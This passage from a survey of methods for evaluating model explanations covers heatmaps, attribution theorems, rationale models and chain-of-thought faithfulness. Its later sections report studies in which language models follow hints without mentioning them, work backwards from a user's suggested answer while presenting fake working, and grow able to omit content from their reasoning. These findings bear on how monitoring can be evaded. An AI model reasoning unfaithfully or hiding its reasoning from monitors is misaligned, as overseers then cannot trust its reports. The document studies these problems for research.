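Averaging scores over many photographs ranks a faithful method above an unfaithful one only if the network uses the intended evidence often enough. Suppose the faithful method scores 0.9 where the network relies mainly on the cow and 0.3 elsewhere, while a method that ignores the network scores 0.7 everywhere. If the network relies mainly on the cow in a fraction s of the photographs, the faithful method averages 0.3 + 0.6s. It therefore scores higher only if s is above two thirds, and we can't work out s from the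 network's accuracy.

### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama (2023) names this difficulty in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. When an explanation does badly in a test, the tester doesn't know whether to blame the explanation or the model. Looking at the heatmap won't settle it because, as Mucsányi and colleagues note, a surprising heatmap may come from a bad method or may correctly expose a bug in the model.

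Synthetic data don't remove the problem. Akhavan Rahnama describes a benchmark whose data generator specifies which features matter for each cluster of points. The generator treats horizontal position as irrelevant for one cluster, but the trained network used it to separate that cluster from its neighbours. The benchmark would penalise an explanation for reporting this.

The problem also affects tests without annotations. Suppose LIME marks a bird's body as important, and the network still answers "bird" after someone blanks out the body. This lowers LIME's score on the test, while Akhavan Rahnama blames the network for a wrong answer about the altered image. But perhaps neither is at fault, because the network may recognise birds by either the body or the surroundings. In that case, LIME was right that the body mattered.

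Akhavan Rahnama extends the argument to tests that randomise a network's weights, since a randomised network might still make meaningful predictions. This objection is less convincing because the tester can measure the randomised network's accuracy.

References taken from a model that people can read avoid the blame problem. Logistic regression, for example, adds up w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … to get the log odds of its answer, where each w is a weight and each x a feature value. The tester still has to choose a definition of importance. If the weights are 2 and 1 and the input values are 0.5 and 3, the first feature has the larger weight but the second contributes more (3 against 1). Akhavan Rahnama prefers the contributions because the weights are the same for every input, so they can't be specific to one prediction. The main limitation of these references is that a method may explain logistic regression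 correctly and still fail on a neural network.

### One method, three networks

*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) argues that scoring explanations against human outlines mainly evaluates the model. It responds to the chest X-ray study by Saporta and colleagues, which presented poor overlap with radiologists' outlines as a weakness of heatmap methods.

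Baniecki and colleagues trained a similar network, then trained two versions of it further. One learned to produce Grad-CAM heatmaps that matched the radiologists' outlines, and the other learned to produce heatmaps outside them. The hit rate is the share of heatmaps whose hottest point lies inside the outline.

| Finding | Network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
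| Atelectasis | trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | trained away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central chest area) | original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | trained towards the outlines | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | trained away from the outlines | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM produced all the explanations, so the differences in hit rate must come from the networks. For atelectasis, the AUC would not have indicated these differences.

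However, the experiment doesn't show that the networks started using different evidence. The extra training rewarded the heatmaps directly, so a network could have learned to produce different heatmaps while still using much the same parts of the X-ray. The results better support the paper's more modest claim that such a score measures the combination of a model and a method.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Baniecki and colleagues trained each combination of three architectures and four explanation methods towards and away from the outlines, then measured the gap between the two scores. Both the architecture and the method affected the gap. In a regression, replacing a DenseNet with a Swin transformer widened it by 0.058, while replacing plain gradients with LRP narrowed it by 0.044.

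### Trusting the explanation and grading the model

Some researchers use the same scores but trust the explanation method, so they count a low score against the model. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, averages pointing game scores and a measure of overlap over a whole dataset and proposes reporting the result alongside accuracy.

In one experiment, two networks learned to classify images of handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner. The first trained on images in which the colour indicated the digit, and the second on images with random colours. On test images where the colour indicated the digit, the networks were 99.6% and 98.1% accurate, respectively. But the hottest point of the gradient heatmap lay on the digit in only 4.8% of images for the first network, compared with 69.9% for the second. In a separate test with random colours, the first network's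 accuracy fell to 46.1%, confirming that it relied on the colour.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance. A low score on the digit is a warning whatever the network uses instead. But it isn't clear how low the score has to be. Bang and colleagues also trained networks to recognise smiles. The hottest point was never on the mouth when hair colour predicted the label in training, but it was there in only 26.3% of cases even when the training data were balanced. Someone who saw only the balanced network might have suspected a shortcut there too.

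Three networks trained on the balanced data had quite different heatmaps, although all were 92% to 93% accurate. The hottest point lay on the mouth in 84% of images for one network and 0.2% for another, which favoured the nose. The third used both, judging by its heatmaps. The networks may well rely on different features, but the only evidence for this comes from Grad-CAM. Covering the mouths would have been a better test.

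The score also depends on the explanation method. Bang and colleagues compared 195 networks trained on ImageNet. With plain gradients, the average overlap with the object boxes ranged from 0 to 0.2. With Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the networks, the overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but their gradient heatmaps tend to be blocky, so the researchers advise against comparing scores across architectures. Networks with higher scores weren't better at learning a second image task from very few examples.

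Grading a model in this way requires independent evidence that the explanation method is faithful. If that evidence is the method's score on the same kind of benchmark, the argument is circular.

### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee

To grade a model, the tester needs to infer from an attribution whether the model responds to a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't guarantee this. Both methods have two properties:

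- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image or the training data.
- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

An example with one feature, whose baseline value is 0 and input value is 1, shows why this is a problem. Completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0), whatever f does between or near those two values. The four models below are linear between the values shown.

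| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | f(1.5) | Attribution | Effect of slightly raising the input from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | output rises |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | output falls |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | output falls |

A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean raising the feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean the model ignores the feature. Linearity allows the same construction with more features, because a model can depend on just one of them.

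The theorem covers any rule that decides from the attribution alone whether a model responds to a feature. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is its chance of correctly finding none. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that the tester considers possible. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than a coin toss. It assumes that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, as they do for ordinary neural networks, and that the baseline includes values some distance from the input.

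The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on trained networks, using eight datasets. They asked which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so the result may not apply to a whole watermark.

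SHAP is right that model C's output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, but that difference doesn't show how a small change in the feature would affect the output. To answer a specific question like this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the output, which is an intervention test.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* examines how well explanations reveal faulty networks. The researchers trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one class. To confirm the fault, they added the tag, pattern or blur to images of other classes. Faulty networks switched to the indicated class more than 85% of the time, while normal networks did so less than 10% of the time.

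When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps of both the faulty and the normal networks highlighted it. The researchers compared these heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, scoring visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. For gradients on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one. On X-rays of hands, it was 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the normal one. An engineer who judged these networks by their heatmaps could easily have rejected a normal one.

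Missing a real fault is more serious. An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one, and heatmaps of those images can't highlight it. The heatmaps of faulty and normal networks differed somewhat on such images, but an engineer who has only the faulty network can't make that comparison. Even on images with the blurred background, the methods were poor at revealing that a network relied on it.

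The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for faulty networks. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

| What people saw besides the predictions | Not warned about possible shortcuts | Warned |
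|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but the median rating fell below the midpoint only among people who were warned and saw concept scores. Some of the caution was misplaced. People who were not warned and saw influential training images gave the normal network a median rating of 3 as well, compared with 4 from those who saw only its predictions.

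### When the explanation is part of the model

A developer can build the explanation into the model instead of relying on a separate explanation method. In the two-part text models described earlier, the classifier receives only the words a selector picks, so those words look like a faithful explanation by design.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how an accurate model can fail to reason as intended. Suppose the selector contains a hidden classifier that reads the whole film review. The selector passes on the first word if the hidden classifier judges the review positive, and the first two words if it judges the review negative. The second part of the model then only has to count the words to be as accurate as the hidden classifier. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves more generally that, if labels have no noise and there are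 at least as many features as classes, selecting a single feature is enough to encode the label.

People would quickly notice if explanations consisted of only the first word or two. Zheng and colleagues therefore also describe a selector that passes on the three most positive words after a positive decision and the three most negative after a negative one. In "great acting, but a dull, confused and endless plot", it might select "dull", "confused" and "endless". These words would probably match an annotator's marks closely. But the selector picks them after the hidden classifier has decided, and they don't show why it decided that way.

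The experiments show that the selections are hard to understand, but not that trained models use such a code. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words with near-synonyms and kept the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The selection still changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for another. In the first model, which was also the more accurate, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples and then tried to match selections to sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would have given about 40.

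### A perfect network with an irrelevant explanation

The graph networks that select their own evidence have the same two-part structure. Azzolin and colleagues use a similar code to prove that the networks' explanations can be irrelevant.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that a function φ gives each graph G its correct label. It also assumes that every graph contains the same special nodes, one node z_y for each label y, and that the selector treats each node as either fully relevant or irrelevant. Then there are a selector e and a classifier g with

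e(G) = z_φ(G) and g(z_y) = y

such that the complete network has the lowest possible expected loss. This holds for five designs, called GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN.

The special nodes appear in every graph, so their presence carries no information about the label. The solution is optimal because every prediction is correct and the explanation contains just one node, so neither the penalty for errors nor the penalty for long explanations could be lower. The theorem shows that this solution exists, but not that training will find it.

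In the paper's example, each graph has red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red, and 0 otherwise. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then passes the classifier the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if not. The classifier returns 1 for violet and 0 for green. A graph with 7 red and 4 blue nodes gets the correct label, 0, and the explanation is "the green node". Swapping the roles of green and violet in both parts would produce the same labels.

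An annotation that marked the red and blue nodes would expose this explanation, but not a selector that encodes the label in which plausible nodes it chooses, as Zheng and colleagues' selector does with words. Someone could also train a network to conceal what it relies on by giving plausible explanations.

Azzolin and colleagues then checked whether existing measures of faithfulness would reject such explanations. They trained three kinds of network to give explanations known to be irrelevant, such as background pixels for handwritten digits and punctuation for film reviews. Each measure altered a graph in up to 50 ways. The table shows the percentage of these explanations that each measure rejected, as a range over the three networks. The last column shows results for a new measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST).

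| Data | Keep only the explanation | Delete the explanation | Replace the rest with part of another graph | Delete random edges outside the explanation | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–3 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21–70 | 4–5 | 99 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| Film reviews | 8–51 | 9–44 | 7–14 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

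The coloured graphs show how a measure can miss the problem. In the graph with 7 red and 4 blue nodes, keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, so blue isn't ahead and the answer is still 0. Deleting edges also leaves the answer at 0, because it doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes. EST keeps the explanation and tries many subsets of the rest of the graph. If it deletes five red nodes, blue is ahead by 4 to 2, the answer changes to 1, and EST rejects the explanation.

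A measure that rejected everything would score 100% in this table, so Azzolin and colleagues also tried explanations that included all the relevant evidence. EST accepted them, while the measure that uses part of another graph wrongly rejected them. EST still has two weaknesses. An altered graph may change the answer just because it is unfamiliar, and EST can't detect irrelevant extra material. One GSAT network returned every film review in full as its own explanation, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

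Azzolin and colleagues also found irrelevant explanations in networks they trained in the ordinary way, with settings that favoured short explanations. On the coloured graphs, EST rejected 59% to 87% of the explanations from networks that were at least 98% accurate. On the digits, a GSAT network highlighted the digit, and EST rejected only 2% of its explanations. An SMGNN network highlighted the background, and EST rejected more than 99%. Tai and colleagues had found that weak pressure for short explanations lets in redundant edges, so developers can make this pressure too strong or too weak.

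### When plausibility is the goal

An explanation that matches people's expectations can be useful in itself. A program that highlights the evidence in a text for pupils should highlight what a teacher would, whether or not the program used that evidence. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) acknowledges that explanations have a social and communicative role, and proposes crediting language models with producing plausible reasons but not with explaining their decisions.

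*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) treats plausibility as a question of fairness in hate speech moderation. If explanations make less sense for posts about some groups than others, people in those groups may trust the system less. The paper reports that training on human marks made explanations more plausible, and that a second training objective, which removed demographic information from the network's internal representation, narrowed the differences between groups.

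Developers often hope for more from such training, namely that the model will be "right for the right reasons". They usually minimise

prediction error + λ × (mismatch between explanation and annotation)

where λ sets how much the annotation counts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* compares this approach with one that uses the annotation to alter the training images. The task was to recognise items of clothing on photographic backgrounds, with a coloured patch, the type of background or an overall tint as the shortcut. Training on the heatmaps raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Even these gains may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose λ using the same test images.

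The extra images helped most when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, as with the patch. A tint covers the clothing too, so cutting out the background doesn't remove the tint.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models to focus on words that people had marked. This sometimes helped, for example when BERT recognised arguments on new topics, but the results varied by task and model. The gains were no larger when the marked words were more informative by the usual sufficiency measure. The earlier studies they review had equally mixed results. Fel and colleagues' vision transformer, which became both more accurate and more human-like after training on human maps, is therefore an encouraging case but not a reliable guide to how other models will respond.

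After a developer trains a model on an annotation, agreement with that annotation is no longer independent evidence about the model. The chest X-ray networks show how much this training alone can change the agreement score.

### What a test report should state

A bare statement that a method scored 0.62 against human outlines could belong in any of the four cells. To make the score interpretable, the person who reports it should state:

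- **What the score grades.** This can be the explanation method, the model or the combination. To grade one of them, the tester needs separate evidence about the other.
- **What the reference records.** Readers need to know who made it, under what instructions, and which of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' two meanings of "ground truth" applies. If several references are defensible, the results for each should appear separately, as *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) recommends.
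- **What the model uses.** The best evidence is an intervention on the same inputs that the tester scored. Without such evidence, the report should call the result plausibility.
- **How simple alternatives score.** These include a heatmap that ignores the model, and the same method applied to a control model that doesn't use the annotated evidence.
- **Where else the annotation played a part.** Developers may have used it to train the model or to tune the explanation method.
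- **How much the score varies.** An average can hide large differences between classes or between networks that differ only in their random starting point.
- **How the tester measured faithfulness.** Since the available measures can conflict, the report should name the measure and the alterations that the tester tried.

For the photographs of cows, an interpretable result might read: "The heatmaps put 62% of their total on the cow, compared with 55% for a fixed heatmap centred on the image. Replacing the meadow with another background changed 4% of the predictions, and painting meadow over the cow changed 93%." A reader could see that the network relied mainly on the cow, and that the explanation method did only slightly better than a heatmap that ignores the network.

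## Correct answers and written reasoning in language models

Language models can write their own explanations. Given a maths problem, a model usually writes out steps, known as a chain of thought, before it states its answer. A correct answer does not guarantee that the steps are valid or faithful. They are valid if every step is true or follows from earlier ones and no necessary step is missing. They are faithful if they describe how the model reached the answer.

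A knowledgeable reader can check from the text alone whether written reasoning is valid, but this check doesn't show how the model reached the answer. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be right. If a model worked this way and wrote it down, the text would faithfully describe an invalid method. A model can also write a valid solution that it didn't use to reach its answer.

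Unlike a heatmap computed after a prediction, steps written before an answer can help produce it. A language model produces text piece by piece, and whatever it has already written becomes part of the input for the next piece.

### Flawed steps behind correct answers in small models

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 written solutions from three small language models. The questions tested school maths (GSM8K), science (ARC) and combining facts from several Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA). The table shows how many of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

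| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Maths | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Combining facts | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

Three other language models judged each step, giving 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a partly flawed one and 0 for a wrong one. A majority vote decided each step's score, and a solution counted as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8.

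This cut-off is stricter on short solutions than on long ones. A solution with one wrong step out of four averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while one with a single wrong step out of ten averages 0.9 and passes, even if everything else depends on that step. A two-step solution with one partial flaw also averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, which is harsh. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 but reports the percentages only for 0.8, and acknowledges that averaging can miss a failure of the argument as a whole.

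The judges agreed fairly well with each other on a sample of 500 steps (a kappa of 0.657), but they could share the same mistakes. The paper's appendix also conflicts with its main text, naming different judges and describing a yes-or-no test of whether a supplied context fully supports the step. A true step based on general knowledge could fail that test just because the context doesn't mention it. This might inflate the percentages most for questions about combining facts, where they are highest. The study is reasonable evidence that small models often reach correct answers through bad steps, but I would not put much weight on the exact range of 50% to 69%.

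In Advani's opening example, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. Advani points out that 0.2 should be 0.15, but the multiplication is also wrong, because 80 × 0.2 is 16. The two errors cancel, so the answer is right. A model that had done the multiplication it wrote down would have answered 16, so these steps are probably neither valid nor faithful.

Asking the models to criticise their own reasoning made the scores slightly worse. Giving them reference material improved the scores for maths and for combining facts. But the maths material was a breakdown of the correct solution, so the models may have copied better steps from it.

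### Who checks the reasoning of stronger models

The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and comparable percentages for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find. Few people can check thousands of difficult solutions, so researchers usually have other language models do it. The accuracy of the results therefore depends on how well those models judge the solutions.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, had four lighter models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each look for errors in 600 step-by-step solutions. Overall, the models correctly identified the first wrong step in 58% to 67% of cases. They did better when a step was logically invalid (71% to 77%) than on a group of problems that included missing conditions (47% to 61%). A judge with this accuracy could easily pass a solution that leaves out something essential.

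Telling the judges the correct answer didn't consistently help. Of 12 comparisons, 11 showed no significant difference, and the difference in the other was negligible. Ling and colleagues conclude that flaws in reasoning don't come from uncertainty about the answer. But this part of their study tested how well models find errors, not how well they reason.

Stronger models can also have trouble judging their own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write a correct answer with deliberately flawed reasoning. Each model then judged whether its own text fitted that description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.58, and GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score can mean that the model failed to recognise the flaw or failed to write one.

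A high score isn't necessarily reassuring either. In a medical test, more self-consistent models also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. A model can make the same conceptual error when it writes and when it checks.

### The best case for inferring valid reasoning from correct answers

Developers train many recent models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to a question, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one. The program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the written reasoning. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

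Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this also favours valid reasoning. Their premise is that valid reasoning is more likely than invalid reasoning to end in a correct answer. Let v be the share of responses with valid reasoning, a the chance that valid reasoning gives a correct answer, and b the chance that invalid reasoning does. The premise is a > b, and the average reward is

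μ = v × a + (1 − v) × b

Training uses each response's advantage, which is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. For a large group of responses, the average advantages are

valid reasoning: (a − μ) / σ = (1 − v)(a − b) / σ

invalid reasoning: (b − μ) / σ = −v(a − b) / σ

If a > b, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes valid reasoning more common.

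Suppose 30 of 100 responses have valid reasoning, and the answer is correct in a fraction a = 0.9 of the valid responses and b = 0.4 of the invalid ones. Then 27 valid responses and 28 invalid ones are correct. The average advantage is about 0.70 for valid reasoning and −0.30 for invalid reasoning, so training favors valid reasoning on average. But the 28 invalid responses with correct answers each get the same advantage as the 27 valid ones, and they make up just over half of the correct answers.

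The premise also determines how much a single correct answer tells us. By Bayes' rule,

odds of valid reasoning, given a correct answer = v / (1 − v) × a / b

In the example, a correct answer raises the probability of valid reasoning from 30% to 49%. On a yes-or-no question, b is around 0.5 even if the model guesses, so a correct answer can at most roughly double the odds of valid reasoning. A correct answer is stronger evidence when it is a long number that a model is unlikely to get right by luck.

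### How a shortcut can win even if the premise holds

Wen and colleagues treat all invalid reasoning as one group, which can hide a shortcut that produces correct answers. For example, a model might answer some multiple-choice questions by picking the longest option and then writing a justification for it.

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Correct | Difference from the average of 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
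| Valid reasoning | 20% | 80% | +33 points |
| Picks the longest option | 20% | 95% | +48 points |
| Other invalid reasoning | 60% | 20% | −27 points |

Invalid reasoning as a whole leads to correct answers only 39% of the time, so the premise holds at first. Training still favours the shortcut most. As the shortcut spreads, average accuracy rises, and once it passes 80%, training starts to discourage valid reasoning. By then, invalid reasoning leads to correct answers more often than valid reasoning does, so the premise no longer holds. Wen and colleagues' conclusion that valid reasoning keeps increasing therefore requires the premise to hold throughout training, not just at the start.

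They acknowledge that the premise can fail. A model may have picked up biases that happen to produce correct answers, and training could then reinforce those biases. Whether this happens depends largely on the questions, as it did with the image and graph datasets.

### Counting only answers with valid reasoning

Wen and colleagues developed their argument in response to a puzzling result about Pass@K, a common measure of the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the correct answer. Trained models do better than their untrained versions on a single attempt, but the untrained versions often catch up when K is large. Some researchers concluded that training only increases how often a model uses reasoning it already had.

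Wen and colleagues suspected that the untrained models were reaching many correct answers through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one attempt to have both a correct answer and valid reasoning. If d of n sampled responses meet both conditions,

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K responses from n. Pass@K uses the same formula but counts every correct answer. With four responses, two correct answers and only one of those with valid reasoning, Pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

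The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on maths by this kind of reinforcement learning. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US maths competition, the trained version kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was less apparent on two easier sets of problems, and it showed no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

The judge was a much smaller language model, which checked each solution several times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if at least one, most or all of the checks approved it, and they confirmed some of the hardest cases by hand. Any mistaken approvals probably help the untrained model, since it needs only one approved solution in 1,024 to succeed. A more worrying possibility is that the judge rejected correct but terse solutions, because valid reasoning had to be complete as well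 as accurate. The untrained model may have written more of these.

During training, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose steadily, as the theory predicts. But after 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, while a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with valid reasoning. So training can improve both accuracy and reasoning while accuracy still overstates how good the reasoning is.

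Ling and colleagues warn that rewarding answers alone can favour invalid steps that happen to reach the correct answer. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tested the related ability to recover from mistakes. They gave a small model 100 maths problems, each with a flawed first step already written. The model reached the right answer on 20% of them before training and 19% after training with rewards for correct answers only.

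A one-point difference on 100 problems could easily be chance. The training was also brief and compared only two responses per question, while the derivation by Wen and colleagues assumes a large group, so the result doesn't refute them. But it gives no sign that the training taught the model to notice a bad step. Including flawed first steps in the training raised the success rate to 24%, but that gain is also too small to rule out chance.

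### Hints that models use but don't mention

Even valid steps may not be the ones that led to the answer. Researchers often test this by changing the question, a method that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes in detail. A model answers a multiple-choice question. The tester then repeats the question with a hint for a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the tester counts its written reasoning as unfaithful.

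According to Zaman and Srivastava, Chen and colleagues (2025) used tests of this kind and found that models' written reasoning often leaves out hints that changed their answers. Chen and colleagues still consider written reasoning useful for detecting unwanted behaviour, but they warn against relying on it alone. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

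Newer models mention hints more often, but not always in the answer they present to the user. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text before that answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 such models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of cases, neither the thinking text nor the final answer mentioned the hint. The final answer alone left it out in more than half of the cases. The models differed widely. The hint appeared only in the thinking text in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

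These percentages also depend on how the tester decides whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic methods to the same kind of data. One rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, and the other rated 82.6% as faithful. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the two results differed by 43 percentage points.

The hinted answer was wrong in Young's cases, so they aren't direct evidence about correct answers. But a model that follows a wrong hint without mentioning it would presumably do the same with a right one. It would then give a correct answer with a tidy argument, and nobody would have a reason to suspect that it had used the hint.

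Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that influenced a large network, so it may be accurate but incomplete. They support this by showing that models sometimes needed reasoning that didn't mention the hint to reach their answers. Replacing all of that reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

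The researchers also asked the models the same questions many times. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two had less than a 50% chance. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers 16 attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of about 13% is enough to reach 90%, and someone who reads a single response would usually miss the hint. For a tester, whether the omitted part decided the answer matters more than whether the reasoning was incomplete or unfaithful, and in these tests the omitted part did decide the answer.

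### A model that adds one way and explains another

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features affect each other and checked important connections by changing features in the original model.

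"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel computations. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. The model also uses its internal features for adding last digits outside arithmetic problems. In a journal citation, it used them to complete the year 1995, and replacing the feature for "6 + 9" with the one for "9 + 9" changed the year to 1998.

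When asked how it got 95, the model said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in schools. Those steps are valid, but Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had used the same parallel computations as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

The model wrote this explanation after giving its answer, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also studied steps that came before the answer. In one problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model worked backwards from 4, dividing it by 5, and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model's output away from 0.8. In an easier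 problem with the square root of 64, the model calculated the root as 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

The same model can therefore write faithful steps for one problem and unfaithful ones for another. How often each happens is unknown, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the cases where their method worked. It gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of the model's computation.

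### Hard problems without written working

Written steps are more likely to reflect how a model reached its answer if it can't solve the problem without them. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it writes out its steps and 15% of the time when it has to answer immediately. Writing the steps must then change the result on at least 75% of the problems. This is similar to capping the accuracy of the original evidence in a planted dataset. The gap doesn't prove that the model uses the steps as a reader would, but it does rule out that they have no effect on its answers.

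That argument now covers fewer problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was problems that would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes.

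GPT-6 Astra may not need any of the steps it writes out when solving a ten-minute problem. The written solution can still be faithful to how the model reached its answer, but a correct answer is now weaker evidence that it is.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网, AISI gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, so the test shows only that they can. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

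### Passing a check without doing the task

When a model works as an agent, using software to carry out a long task, a program often checks the result because there is no answer to compare with a key. For example, the program may run tests on code the agent wrote. In these cases, the accuracy assumption is that an agent that passes the check has done the task.

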